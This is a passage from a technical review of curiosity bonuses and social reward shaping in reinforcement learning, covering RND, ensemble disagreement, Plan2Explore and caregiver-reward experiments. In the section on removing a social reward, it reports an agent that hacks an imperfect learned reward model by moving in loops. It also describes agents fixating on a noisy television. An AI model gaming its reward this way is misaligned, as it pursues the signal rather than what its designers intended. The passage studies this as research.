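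The PAC-MDP and regret guarantees also assume that the planner finds an optimal or near-optimal policy for its model and bonus. Dreamer improves its policy by gradient steps on imagined trajectories and can settle on a poor policy. The return the model predicts for that policy, including the bonus, may be lower than the true return of the optimal policy, in which case the proof of the regret bound fails even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

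## Experiments with curiosity bonuses in learned world models

The proofs about exploration bonuses assume a small number of states or a well-calibrated model. An agent that learns from camera images usually has neither, so most of the evidence about curiosity in such agents comes from experiments. Researchers train an agent with a bonus and measure how much environment reward it earns, or how useful its world model is for later tasks. The results depend heavily on how the bonus is computed.

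### Five ways to compute a bonus

Programs usually pass each observation x through a network φ that turns it into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*. They then compute the bonus by comparing features rather than raw images.

For a *prediction-error* bonus, a network f predicts the next features from the current observation and action. The bonus is the squared error:

C = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

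*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on this bonus alone, without any game score. When f had to predict raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details made up much of the prediction error. When f instead predicted features from a network with fixed random weights, the agents collected more game reward than random play in 70% of the Atari games.

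*Random network distillation* (RND), the bonus from the Cliff Walking tests, replaces the next observation with the output of the fixed random network, g. The predictor, ĝ, learns to copy that output on the observations the agent has seen:

C = ‖ĝ(xₜ) − g(xₜ)‖²

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the lack of data is a sign of novelty. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness because its target network g always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids the third cause if the predictor network ĝ has a suitable design.

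*Ensemble disagreement* uses K networks that all predict the next features. They start from different weights and train on different samples of the data. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

C = (1/K) Σ ‖fₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖², with k running from 1 to K,

where f̄ is the average prediction. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five networks. The next observation doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent can compute the bonus for an action without taking it.

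*Learning progress* is the amount by which the predictor has improved. One version that Latyshev and Panov list is the difference in its error over several steps of training:

C = (error of an older copy of the predictor) − (error of the current predictor)

*Nearest-neighbour novelty* needs no predictor. The program stores past observations and measures how far the current one is from those most like it. Hester and Stone (2015), in *Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots*, used

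C = min ‖s − s′‖₁,

where s′ ranges over the states in which the agent has already tried the same action, and the distance is the sum of the differences in each state variable. Later methods often use the distance to the kth nearest neighbour instead, which is large wherever the agent has collected few observations.

To compare the five, suppose that pressing a button makes a screen show 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the prediction-error bonus settles at 0.25. If five networks predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 early in training, the variance of their predictions is 0.04. With more data they all approach 0.5, and the variance goes to zero. If the older copy of the predictor still predicts 0, its average squared error is 0.5, so the learning progress is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This also goes to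 zero once the older copy has caught up.

The table shows what happens to each bonus after very many presses of three different buttons.

| Bonus | Always shows 1 | Shows 0 or 1 at random | Shows a new random picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | fades | stays at 0.25 | stays high |
| RND | fades | fades | fades only if ĝ also copies g well on new pictures |
| Disagreement | fades | fades | fades |
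| Learning progress | fades | fades | fades |
| Nearest-neighbour novelty | fades | fades | stays high, unless the features leave the picture out |

In the watch-or-go example with γ = 0.99, even a small permanent bonus of 0.25 per step for watching gives a discounted return of 25, compared with 10 for going to the goal, so the optimal policy never goes to the goal.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists fading among the serious drawbacks of RND, because ĝ eventually copies g well enough that the signal disappears, possibly before the agent has found everything useful. Rescaling can undo the fading. If a program divides each bonus by the average of recent bonuses, and every raw bonus falls to a tenth of its old size, the average falls by the same factor and the bonus the agent receives stays the same.

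### The noisy television

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested a prediction-error bonus in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing. It received an environment reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With the bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

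The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The curves average only three runs, which is enough to show a large effect but not to tell how often an agent recovers.

The cause is the same as with the random button: the error never goes away, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus by changing channels. A keybunch that a robot arm keeps stirring could have the same effect, as Pathak and colleagues point out. The movement of the keys isn't truly random, but it may be too complicated for the model to learn. (Another agent's behaviour can be hard to predict for the same reason.)

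*Inverse-dynamics features*, which one of the two versions in the maze used, were supposed to prevent this. They come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, so they should leave out noise unrelated to the agent, such as leaves moving in the wind. But here the agent holds the remote control, so its actions change the picture, and training may lead the features to include the screen.

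Burda and colleagues built the maze because they had not seen the problem in their game experiments. The problem did appear in games in the RND study, where the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across. Its final score averaged 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND.

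Pathak and colleagues tested whether a disagreement bonus avoids rewarding the agent for random outcomes. They first used images of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by another 0 and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, the prediction-error bonus was still higher for the 1s than for the 0s. The disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both, because all five networks had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error without a television and better with one.

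This reasoning depends on the networks having enough data to converge. Until they do, disagreement also rewards the agent for watching the television, and they may take a long time to converge on complicated pictures. The bonus must also measure variance in the networks' predictions. When Pathak and colleagues rewarded variance in the networks' errors instead, the agents did significantly worse, because networks can make errors of the same size while predicting quite different things.

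### Exploring before the task is known

An agent can also use curiosity to prepare for tasks it doesn't yet have. Hester and Stone tried this on a small humanoid robot in 2015. Their agent learned its world model with a random forest, a set of decision trees each trained on part of the data. It planned with two bonuses, one for disagreement between the trees and one for nearest-neighbour novelty. They added the novelty bonus because the trees can all make the same wrong prediction, and then their disagreement is zero.

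The robot controlled two joints of its right arm and explored for 400 steps without any task. It found the button on its foot in 7 of 13 trials, while random movement never did. When it was then given tasks, it used the model it had already learned. It did better than a randomly exploring robot at pressing the button and at holding a pink square up to its camera, but learned to hit a cymbal in only one of five trials. In a simulated series of locked rooms, a bonus for learning progress worked poorly. By the time the program measured falling errors in a region, the agent had already learned that region and no longer needed to explore it.

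*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) applied the same idea to agents that learn from images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, starts with a few random episodes and then repeats three steps. First, it trains a world model on all the data so far, along with five small networks that predict the next image's features from the model's internal state and an action. Next, it trains an exploration policy on imagined trajectories, with disagreement between the five networks as the only reward. Then it runs that policy in the environment and adds the new data to the old.

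Training the policy in imagination changes which places the agent seeks out. A model-free agent with a prediction-error bonus receives the bonus only after reaching a new room, so it learns to return to a room that is no longer new. Plan2Explore can simulate walking along a familiar corridor to a door, find that its networks' predictions disagree about what comes next, and learn to go there before it has opened the door. Sekar and colleagues call the first kind of novelty retrospective and the second expected. When they limited the agent to planning one step beyond its stored data, it performed worse.

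They also explain that disagreement is reasonable to seek because it approximates the expected information gain, the bonus that Caron and colleagues analysed. In Plan2Explore, every network assumes the same fixed amount of noise, so the entropy of each network's prediction is constant. Only the entropy of the average prediction varies, and it grows as the networks' predictions move apart. This entropy has no convenient exact formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the networks' predictions instead. An agent that seeks this variance therefore looks for information about the average outcome of its actions, but not about how much the outcomes vary.

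The tests used simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, hop or swing something up, with only images as observations. In the *zero-shot* test, the researchers gave the agent a reward function after exploration. The agent used it to label the stored data, learned to predict the reward, and trained a task policy in imagination without acting in the environment again. Across 20 tasks, the policies came close to those of Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout, and did better on a hopping task. In a *few-shot* test, the agent explored for 1,000 episodes and then practised the task for 100 to 150 more, which was enough to match or beat Dreamer.

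The clearest evidence that exploration produced a more general model comes from experiments with a simulated cheetah. Dreamer learned to run forward, and the researchers then used its data to train policies for running backward and flipping in either direction. These policies did about as well as policies trained on data from random exploration, while policies trained on Plan2Explore's data did well on all four tasks. Each experiment had only three runs, but the difference was large.

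### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Plan2Explore trains one policy to maximize the curiosity bonus and another to maximize the task reward. The task policy uses the shaped reward R + w_c·C with w_c = 0, so the size of the bonus can't change which policy is optimal for the task reward. *DREAMer-VXS*, like SOMBRL, instead trains the acting policy on the sum of the task reward and the bonus. Latyshev and Panov note that such a sum introduces a bias into the original task.

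Curiosity still affects the task policy indirectly, through the data the agent collects. The exploration policy determines which transitions the agent records, and therefore what the world model and the reward predictor can learn. The task policy then trains on their predictions.

The watch-or-go example shows how this can fail. Suppose watching gives a bonus of 1.2 and the exploration policy only watches. The data then contain no example of going, so the reward predictor is never trained on the goal's reward of 10, and the task policy may watch as well, with a regret of 10. The optimal policy for the task reward hasn't changed, but the agent can't find it. If the exploration policy had gone to the goal often enough for the model to learn what happens there, the task policy would go at once, even if the bonus for watching were 100.

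A mistake that more varied data would fix is easier to correct than a shifted optimum. But separating the exploration policy from the task policy doesn't make exploration safe, because the agent acts on the bonus alone while exploring and may take actions that carry a large penalty in the task.

### A comparison of 24 bonuses

Most studies compare a new bonus with a few older ones, often using agents that also differ in other ways. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) puts 24 bonuses into one framework based on DreamerV3. Nine are curiosity bonuses based on prediction, including RND, disagreement and learning progress. Four are entropy bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching rarely visited states, with rarity mostly measured by nearest-neighbour distance. The other eleven are competency bonuses. Some reward the agent for being able to bring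 about many distinguishable outcomes, and others for learning skills that an observer could tell apart.

The agents had separate policies for exploration and for tasks. Before an agent practised a task, the world model's training loss included neither the curiosity bonus nor the task reward, so the bonuses could improve the model only by changing the data the agents collected.

The experiments combined curiosity bonuses with three ways of learning the model's internal state. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the current observation, while NE-Dreamer learns to predict the features of the next one. R2-Dreamer makes the internal state match the features of the current observation and keeps those features from duplicating each other.

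| Test | Steps of exploration | World models | Steps of task practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 control tasks, from body readings | 1 million | DreamerV3 | none |
| Walker, from body readings or images | 1 million | all three | 200,000 |
| Craftax, from images | 5 million | all three | 500,000 |
| Robot kitchen | 1 million | DreamerV3 | none |

Walker is a two-legged body. The agents explored in Walker's standing environment, and the researchers then tested them on standing, walking and running. Craftax is a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, many of which require earlier tools.

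On the 25 control tasks, many of the bonuses produced zero-shot policies that performed about as well as an agent trained on the task reward. In Craftax, the best bonus reached 51% of such an agent's performance. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, while many entropy and competency bonuses that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues think images alone don't explain the difference, since agents that learned from images did well in Walker. They suggest that the long chains of dependent steps in Craftax are harder to model than the physics of a moving body.

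Results in the robot kitchen varied by task. Outside the three tasks chosen for the main comparison, the agent opened the microwave every time with RND but never succeeded with the hinged cabinet under any of the bonuses. With a stove burner, it succeeded under only one bonus, 20% of the time.

For the few-shot tests, the researchers kept the world model and stored data but trained the task policy from scratch, first for 5,000 updates in the fixed model and then in the environment, where the model could also learn. In Craftax, the best result came from DreamerV3 with a bonus called Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies RND by novelty within the current episode. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps in the environment, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had not explored beforehand. That agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

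This makes practice about six times as efficient, not counting the 5 million steps of exploration. Including exploration, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million. If the saving were the same for every new task in the same world, the curious agent would need fewer total steps from the second task onward.

More elaborate bonuses were not reliably better. The table gives the average gain over an agent without prior exploration, across nine combinations of task and world model. Gains are expressed as a percentage of the score of an agent trained fully on the task.

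| Simpler bonus | Gain | Related bonuses with added parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7 | ICM (inverse-dynamics features) | 12.8 |
| | | C-TeC (distance to a future state) | 0.8 |
| Disagreement | 19.8 | MAX | 18.0 |
| | | CIG | 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | NGU | 23.8 |
| APT-style nearest neighbour | −1.7 | Proto-RL | 25.8 |

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity with reconstruction is the strongest combination overall, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Their summary ranks each family by the average of its best four bonuses, chosen after the results were in. The study included nine curiosity bonuses but only four entropy bonuses, so the entropy average had to include the worst one. Proto-RL, an entropy bonus, has the highest gain in the table above. Keller and colleagues also adapted every bonus to Dreamer, some of them heavily. For example,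 NGU's memory normally covers a whole episode, but in imagination it covered only a rollout of 15 steps. A poor result may therefore be due to the adaptation.

Which bonus does best can also depend on the measure. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 curiosity bonuses and compared it with real flies. They compared how the flies turned and checked whether activity in the agent's network predicted a turn many seconds ahead, as activity in a fly's brain does. DIAYN, a competency bonus for learning distinguishable skills, gave the best match.

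### When more imagined training hurts

Keller and colleagues also compared training the task policy in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates before it began to practise, using seven of the best bonuses. In Walker with images, more imagined training improved both the zero-shot score and the score after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but lowered the score after practice. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score improved no further, and the score after practice fell significantly.

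Their explanation is that the model is accurate about familiar parts of the game but inaccurate about the transitions needed to progress further. Suppose the model can predict how to gather wood but not how to make a stone pickaxe. A policy that trains in it for a long time becomes very good at gathering wood. When real practice begins, the policy keeps gathering wood and seldom collects the data the model needs to learn about stone. A policy with less training is worse at first but tries more things.

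The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't separate it from other possible causes. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were trained from scratch in a finished world model, while the policy with 500,000 was trained during exploration, when the model was still changing. That difference could explain some of the decline at 500,000 updates, but not the decline between 5,000 and 50,000, because both of those policies were trained from scratch.

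### Benchmark scores and policy invariance

A benchmark score is the environment reward that one trained policy earned in one environment, so it can't show whether the bonus changed the optimal policy. In the television maze, for example, the bonus and the environment reward were the same with and without the television, but anyone who had seen only the results without it would have concluded that the bonus led the agent to the goal and did no harm.

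An agent can also score well while behaving in ways the task doesn't reward. Burda and colleagues noticed that after their RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that the bonus for such moments stayed high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's data. The jumping doesn't lower the score already earned, so the average of 8,152 doesn't reflect it.

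In many games, seeking novelty also tends to raise the score. In Breakout, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and losing restores the full wall. An agent rewarded only for seeing unfamiliar patterns of bricks therefore has a reason to keep playing well. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games to lead curious players onward. In games where exploration had little to do with the score, a curious agent sometimes did worse than random play. Good results on popular games may therefore be due more to how the games are designed than to the bonus.

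The scores of Plan2Explore and of the 24 bonuses measure how useful the data were. They are not evidence about invariance, because the task policies never received a bonus. Adding the best of the 24 to the task reward could change the optimal policy, and the comparison does not test for this. The shortfall behind the 51% in Craftax has to come from missing data, an inaccurate model or incomplete training of the policy, not from curiosity pulling the task policy away from its goal.

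## Experiments with social signals in artificial agents

An agent's observations of others' behavior can be used in training as a term in the reward, as data for the world model, or as a prediction target in an auxiliary loss. Only the first changes the reward function, so only the first can change which policy is optimal. With the other two, the agent can still learn a poor policy because of the data it collects or the other agents it trains with.

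### Potentials that favour cooperation

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) gives a Q-learning agent a potential function for this game. The state is one of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round.

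They took the potentials from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players who have just cooperated keep cooperating and earn 3 each round, which is worth 30 at γ = 0.9. If both have just defected, they return to cooperation at once, so that state is also worth 30. If only one has defected, both defect for one round and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. (These figures ignore the players' occasional random moves.)

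Babes and colleagues checked all 16 strategies that choose a fixed move for each state. Only three are a best reply to themselves from every state, and Pavlov earns by far the most of these.

Wiewiora showed that adding a potential to Q-learning has the same effect as starting the estimates at the potential's values. In the state after mutual cooperation, the shaped agent's estimates for both moves therefore start at 30. If the opponent cooperates again, cooperating gives 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, so its estimate doesn't change. Defecting gives 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, so its estimate falls. An unshaped agent starts with every estimate at zero, so defecting, which gives a reward of 4, at first looks better than cooperating, which gives 3.

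The table gives the average reward per round over the last 5,000 of 40,000 rounds, from 1,000 runs. Tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move.

| Agent | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against a player that always cooperates: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
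| Q-learning with potentials | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |

The potentials hardly changed the median score against another learner. They helped in the worse runs, where two plain learners often got stuck in mutual defection. Babes and colleagues say the shaped agent cooperated consistently, but it still averaged 2.25 or less in a quarter of its runs.

Against a fixed opponent, the game is an ordinary decision process, and the 1999 theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the optimal policy. Consistent with this, the shaped agent learned to exploit the player that always cooperates as well as the unshaped agent did. Against a learning opponent, the potentials leave the set of equilibria unchanged but affect which one the players reach.

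A plain bonus b for each cooperative move would instead make cooperating the better choice whatever the opponent does, once b is above 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating would give 3 + b and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating would give b and defecting 1. The agent would then become the unconditional cooperator in the first row of the table, which a Q-learner exploits until the cooperator earns about 0.1 per round.

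In these tests, the opponent's learning rate was twice the shaped agent's. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the opponent's current play first, and the advantage from the potentials disappears. The choice of Pavlov also depends on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, more than the 30 from continued cooperation, so Pavlov is no longer a best reply to itself. The players would then need to remember two rounds.

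### Rewards for influence, attention and style

Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for affecting one another. Kölle and colleagues later used a similar measure for messages. Agent k receives the environment reward plus a weighted sum of

D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)]

over the other agents j. The first distribution is what j will probably do given k's actual action, and the second is what j would do on average over the actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. If j turns left half the time on average but 90% of the time after k's action, the divergence is about 0.37. If k's action makes no difference, it is zero.

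The tests used games in which agents collect apples and each can gain at the group's expense, for example by leaving others to clean the river that the apples depend on. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total. In one case, the influencing agent moved only when it was pursuing apples, so the others could tell from its movement whether apples were available.

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) mentions two other rewards of this general kind. One encourages agents to attend to the same things, which helped them learn from experts. The other rewards an agent for increasing the choices available to another agent, which led it to help without knowing the other's goal.

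All three rewards can change the optimal policy, because they reward the agent's current behavior and subtract nothing later. An influence reward of 0.37 per step gives a discounted return of 3.7 at γ = 0.9 if the agent can collect it forever, and the agent can influence others by blocking a corridor as well as by pointing out apples. The good results therefore depend on games in which the easiest way to influence others also helped them.

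Designers of simulated characters often add a reward for imitation, so that a character walks or throws as a person would. In *AMP*, a method that Peng and colleagues published in 2021, a second network D learns to give recorded human movements a score of 1 and the character's own movements a score of −1. The character receives a style reward of

max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²],

which is 1 for a movement that D scores as human and 0 for one it scores as the character's own. A weighted sum of this and the task reward trains the policy.

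Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 10 in 10 steps by shuffling or in 12 steps by walking like a person. With γ = 0.9, shuffling is worth 3.87 and walking is worth 3.14. If each human-like step also earns 0.2, walking is worth 4.57 and becomes optimal, with a regret of 0.74 on the task reward. The designer may well want this, but then style is part of the task, and the task reward alone didn't fully describe it. Nobody wants a bonus above about 1.1 per step, because the robot then gains more by walking past the goal indefinitely than by reaching it.

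### What happens when the social reward stops

A social reward usually depends on someone being present to give it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid where a caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached a green square. The only reward from the environment was a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left, and the agent soon stopped going to the green square.

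Once the caregiver was gone, stopping was the optimal policy because every step forward reduced the agent's reward. When the caregiver was present, reaching the square made up for the losses from up to eight steps forward. The social reward was intended to change the optimal policy, so removing it restored the policy that was optimal under the environment reward alone.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. When the caregiver left, the agent received the predicted reward instead and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. Each doubling of the number of rewards observed reduced the network's error about tenfold.

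The learned reward model also helped in unfamiliar grids. The agent first trained with the caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then practised for 6,000 episodes on grids with five obstacles, using only the predicted reward. It finished with significantly better results than an agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that received the true social reward throughout, though ten runs of each may be too few to detect a modest difference. Predicting the reward is easier than learning a policy here because it only requires recognizing the green square, not finding a way around the obstacles.

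A poor copy led to reward hacking. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the copy on a twelfth of the data, the predicted reward rose during practice while the number of squares reached fell, because the agent had learned to move in loops that the copy mistakenly rewarded. As with the bicycle that rode in circles, the agent could collect the reward on every lap because nothing cancelled it on the way round. A potential-based version of the copy would remove the gain from looping. But it would also preserve the environment's own optimal policy, which is to stay put, and a social reward can't create a new goal if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

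The same method also worked for teaching agents to help. In a second set of grids, a boulder blocked another player's path to its goal, and the caregiver rewarded the learner whenever that player reached the goal. After the caregiver left, agents with the copy kept moving the boulder, while agents without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that rewarding the learner for moving the boulder would have taught it to treat moving boulders as a goal in itself.

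### A mentor's experience in the world model

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003), Price and Boutilier let an agent learn from a mentor without any reward for copying. The observer sees which states the mentor passes through but not which actions it takes. It uses these observations to estimate P̂ₘ(s′ | s), the probability that the mentor moves from s to s′, alongside its own model P̂(s′ | s, a). It then computes the value of each state as

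V(s) = R(s) + γ max[max Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′), Σ P̂ₘ(s′ | s)V(s′)],

where the inner maximum is over the observer's own actions. The second sum treats whatever the mentor does in s as one more action that the observer could take.

Suppose everything the observer has tried in state A leads to states worth at most 2, and it has often seen the mentor go from A through a door into a room. The room is worth 10 under the observer's own reward function. With γ = 0.9 and no reward in A itself, A is then worth 9 instead of at most 1.8, so the observer has a reason to find out how to open the door. It looks for the action whose results most resemble the mentor's movements.

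The mentor's goals don't matter. If the mentor enters the room for something worthless to the observer, the observer gives the room a low value and ignores it. The reward function R also stays the same, so the true optimal policy can't change. Price and Boutilier found that, in a range of grid worlds, observers learned faster than agents without a mentor.

The method assumes, however, that the observer can do what the mentor does. If only the mentor can reach a door handle, the observer will overvalue A and keep trying. Price and Boutilier therefore added a test that discards the mentor's data for a state once the observer has enough evidence that none of its own actions produces the same result. As with R-max, an overestimate at least leads the agent to collect the data that correct it.

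### Learning from experts through a prediction loss

The observer in that method sees the mentor's full state and keeps an explicit table of transitions. Ndousse and colleagues studied agents that see only part of a grid, as an image. The agents' networks learn about other agents through the next-state prediction loss.

The main test was a game called Goal Cycle, in which an agent has to visit three identical-looking goals on a 13 × 13 grid repeatedly in a hidden order. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal in the right order, and −1.5 for a goal in the wrong order. After the first goal, guessing between the other two yields −0.25 on average, so guessing is worthwhile only if the agent remembers the result and uses it afterwards. The expert agents had learned to do this with a small penalty that the researchers gradually increased.

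All the agents that trained alone learned to stop after one goal, for a total reward of 1, even when they had the prediction loss. So did all the agents that trained among experts without the loss. When agents trained among experts and had the loss, most of the five runs ended with higher scores than the experts, while the rest failed completely.

The novices did better than the experts because they let the experts risk guessing wrong. A successful novice waited while an expert tried the goals, then followed once the order was clear. A program trained to imitate the experts directly, with full access to their states and actions, also copied their wrong guesses and scored lower.

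Training the agent to reconstruct the current observation also helped, though less than training it to predict the next one. Some of the benefit therefore came from having any training signal when rewards are rare, and some from learning how the scene, including the experts, would change.

Agents turned from red to blue as they earned rewards and back to red after a mistake, which made social learning more likely by showing novices who was doing well. The penalty also encouraged social learning. When Ndousse and colleagues removed it, the agents learned by trial and error and did not come to rely on the experts. With imperfect experts, novices still did better than agents that trained alone, but they beat the experts in only one run in five. In the larger game of *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, the same loss usually made agents worse.

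Without further training, the novices also followed new experts in a version with four goals, which has six possible orders instead of two, and in two larger grids with walls. In these environments, they did better than agents trained alone or by imitation.

The prediction loss leaves the reward function unchanged, but an agent can still come to depend on experts, because waiting for them is a good policy as long as they are present. In one run, after about 500,000 episodes, the novice's score when alone began to fall as its score among experts rose. When the researchers switched to a mixture of 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, the agent kept its ability to perform in both settings and did better alone than agents that had trained only alone. The reward was the same throughout, so the dependence on experts came from the training conditions.

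### Curious agents watching others

A curiosity bonus can direct an agent's attention to others without any social term. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in the middle of a virtual room, surrounded by coloured spheres. The agent could turn but not move around, and it saw only a quarter of the room at a time. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth or moved at random. Others behaved more like living things, chasing each other, visiting objects, imitating each other or playing peekaboo with the agent. The spheres had no faces or other features, so only their movements set them apart.

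The agent received no environment reward. Its main bonus was a form of learning progress. Storing many old world models to compare with the current one takes too much memory, so the program kept a single running average of the network's weights:

old weights ← 0.9995 × old weights + 0.0005 × current weights.

This average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates. The researchers also tested a version that compares the current model with a copy from a fixed number of updates ago. They set the gap to one update and found that gaps of more than three took too much memory to be practical. With a gap of one, the two models were often too similar to produce a useful signal.

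With the running average, the agent spent far more time on the lifelike spheres than on the random ones. It typically turned to them early in training and lost interest once it could predict them. The agent fixated on random movement in all eight versions of the test with prediction error as the bonus, in seven with disagreement and in four with RND. The result for disagreement conflicts with the tests of Pathak and colleagues, in which that bonus faded for random outcomes. Kim and colleagues report that the models in their ensemble did not settle on the same average prediction for the random spheres, possibly in part because they used only three models.

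*Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents*, by Sano, De Freitas and colleagues, calls the preference for lifelike movement a key driver of the agent's accuracy. The evidence is a correlation across agents with different bonuses, though early attention predicted final accuracy better than early accuracy did. A direct test would change the agent's attention while keeping the bonus the same.

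Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, gave a similar agent a body. Their virtual infant can move around a room, swing its arms and hit two balls. A caregiver stands still and watches until the infant points at something for five steps in a row. The caregiver then plays hide and seek, rolls a ball to the infant or throws a ball around the room, depending on where the infant points. The environment again gave no reward.

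The table below compares the two studies. The middle columns show how accurate the watching agent's world model became, relative to that of an agent that turned at random. The last column shows how often the infant set off one of the caregiver's games.

| Bonus | Accuracy, mixed movements | Accuracy, mostly random movements | Episodes with a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, running average | 7.83 | 13.79 | 14% |
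| Learning progress, fixed interval | 2.20 | 2.46 | 42% |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 91% |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 87% |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 73% |
| None (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 39% |

Learning progress was the best bonus in the first study but the worst in the second, where it led to fewer games than random actions. This may be because the watching agent had moving spheres to learn from at the start, and its difficulty was ignoring the random ones, whereas the infant had to do something unusual before the caregiver did anything. Learning progress rewards an agent only where its predictions have already begun to improve, so it gives little reason to try something for the first time. RND and disagreement reward unfamiliar situations directly. Hester and Stone found the same problem with learning progress in their simulated locked rooms.

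Both sets of figures are imprecise. The standard errors of the two highest accuracy figures are 3.57 and 5.29, and the learning curves of Kim and colleagues show only the best five of ten runs. Their agent also received the exact positions of the spheres in view and information about which spheres interacted. Doyle and colleagues tested each bonus in three runs, but the differences between the highest and lowest rates were much larger than the variation between runs.

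The infant could also start a game without taking part in it. With a prediction-error bonus, it mostly chose the game in which the caregiver rolls a ball, but then spent its time knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms. The ball's movement stayed hard to predict, so the bonus never ran out.

In a second experiment, which used the disagreement bonus, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with responsive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones. The caregiver helped the infant by producing events that the infant could not have produced alone, and never gave a reward.

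### When the bonus is too large or too small

In the two studies above, curiosity was the only reward, so it could not distract the agent from a task. Kovač and colleagues combined a curiosity bonus with a task that required watching another agent. A scripted peer waits for the agent to make eye contact, then shows how to use an object to get an apple, eats the apple and puts everything back. The agent receives the environment reward when it gets an apple for itself. If it uses the object wrongly, for example by pushing a box it should open, the object locks and the agent gets nothing in that episode.

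The bonus depends on N(e), the number of times the agent has already seen a given description e of a grid square during the episode:

C = T · tanh(Σ c/(N(e) + 1)ᴹ),

where the sum runs over the different descriptions in view, and T, c and M are constants. The tanh function keeps the bonus below T however many new things the agent sees.

Kovač and colleagues trained agents with this bonus at three weights. At a weight of 1, the agents were good at making eye contact but seldom got the apple. At 0.25, they got the apple reliably but ignored the peer.

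The large bonus may have had this effect because of how the program describes a square. A box has only a few possible descriptions, such as open or closed. The description of the peer includes where it is looking, where it is pointing and what it last did, so a moving peer keeps producing new ones. A bonus for novelty alone therefore partly rewards watching the peer. The counts also restart in every episode, so the bonus doesn't fade over the course of training.

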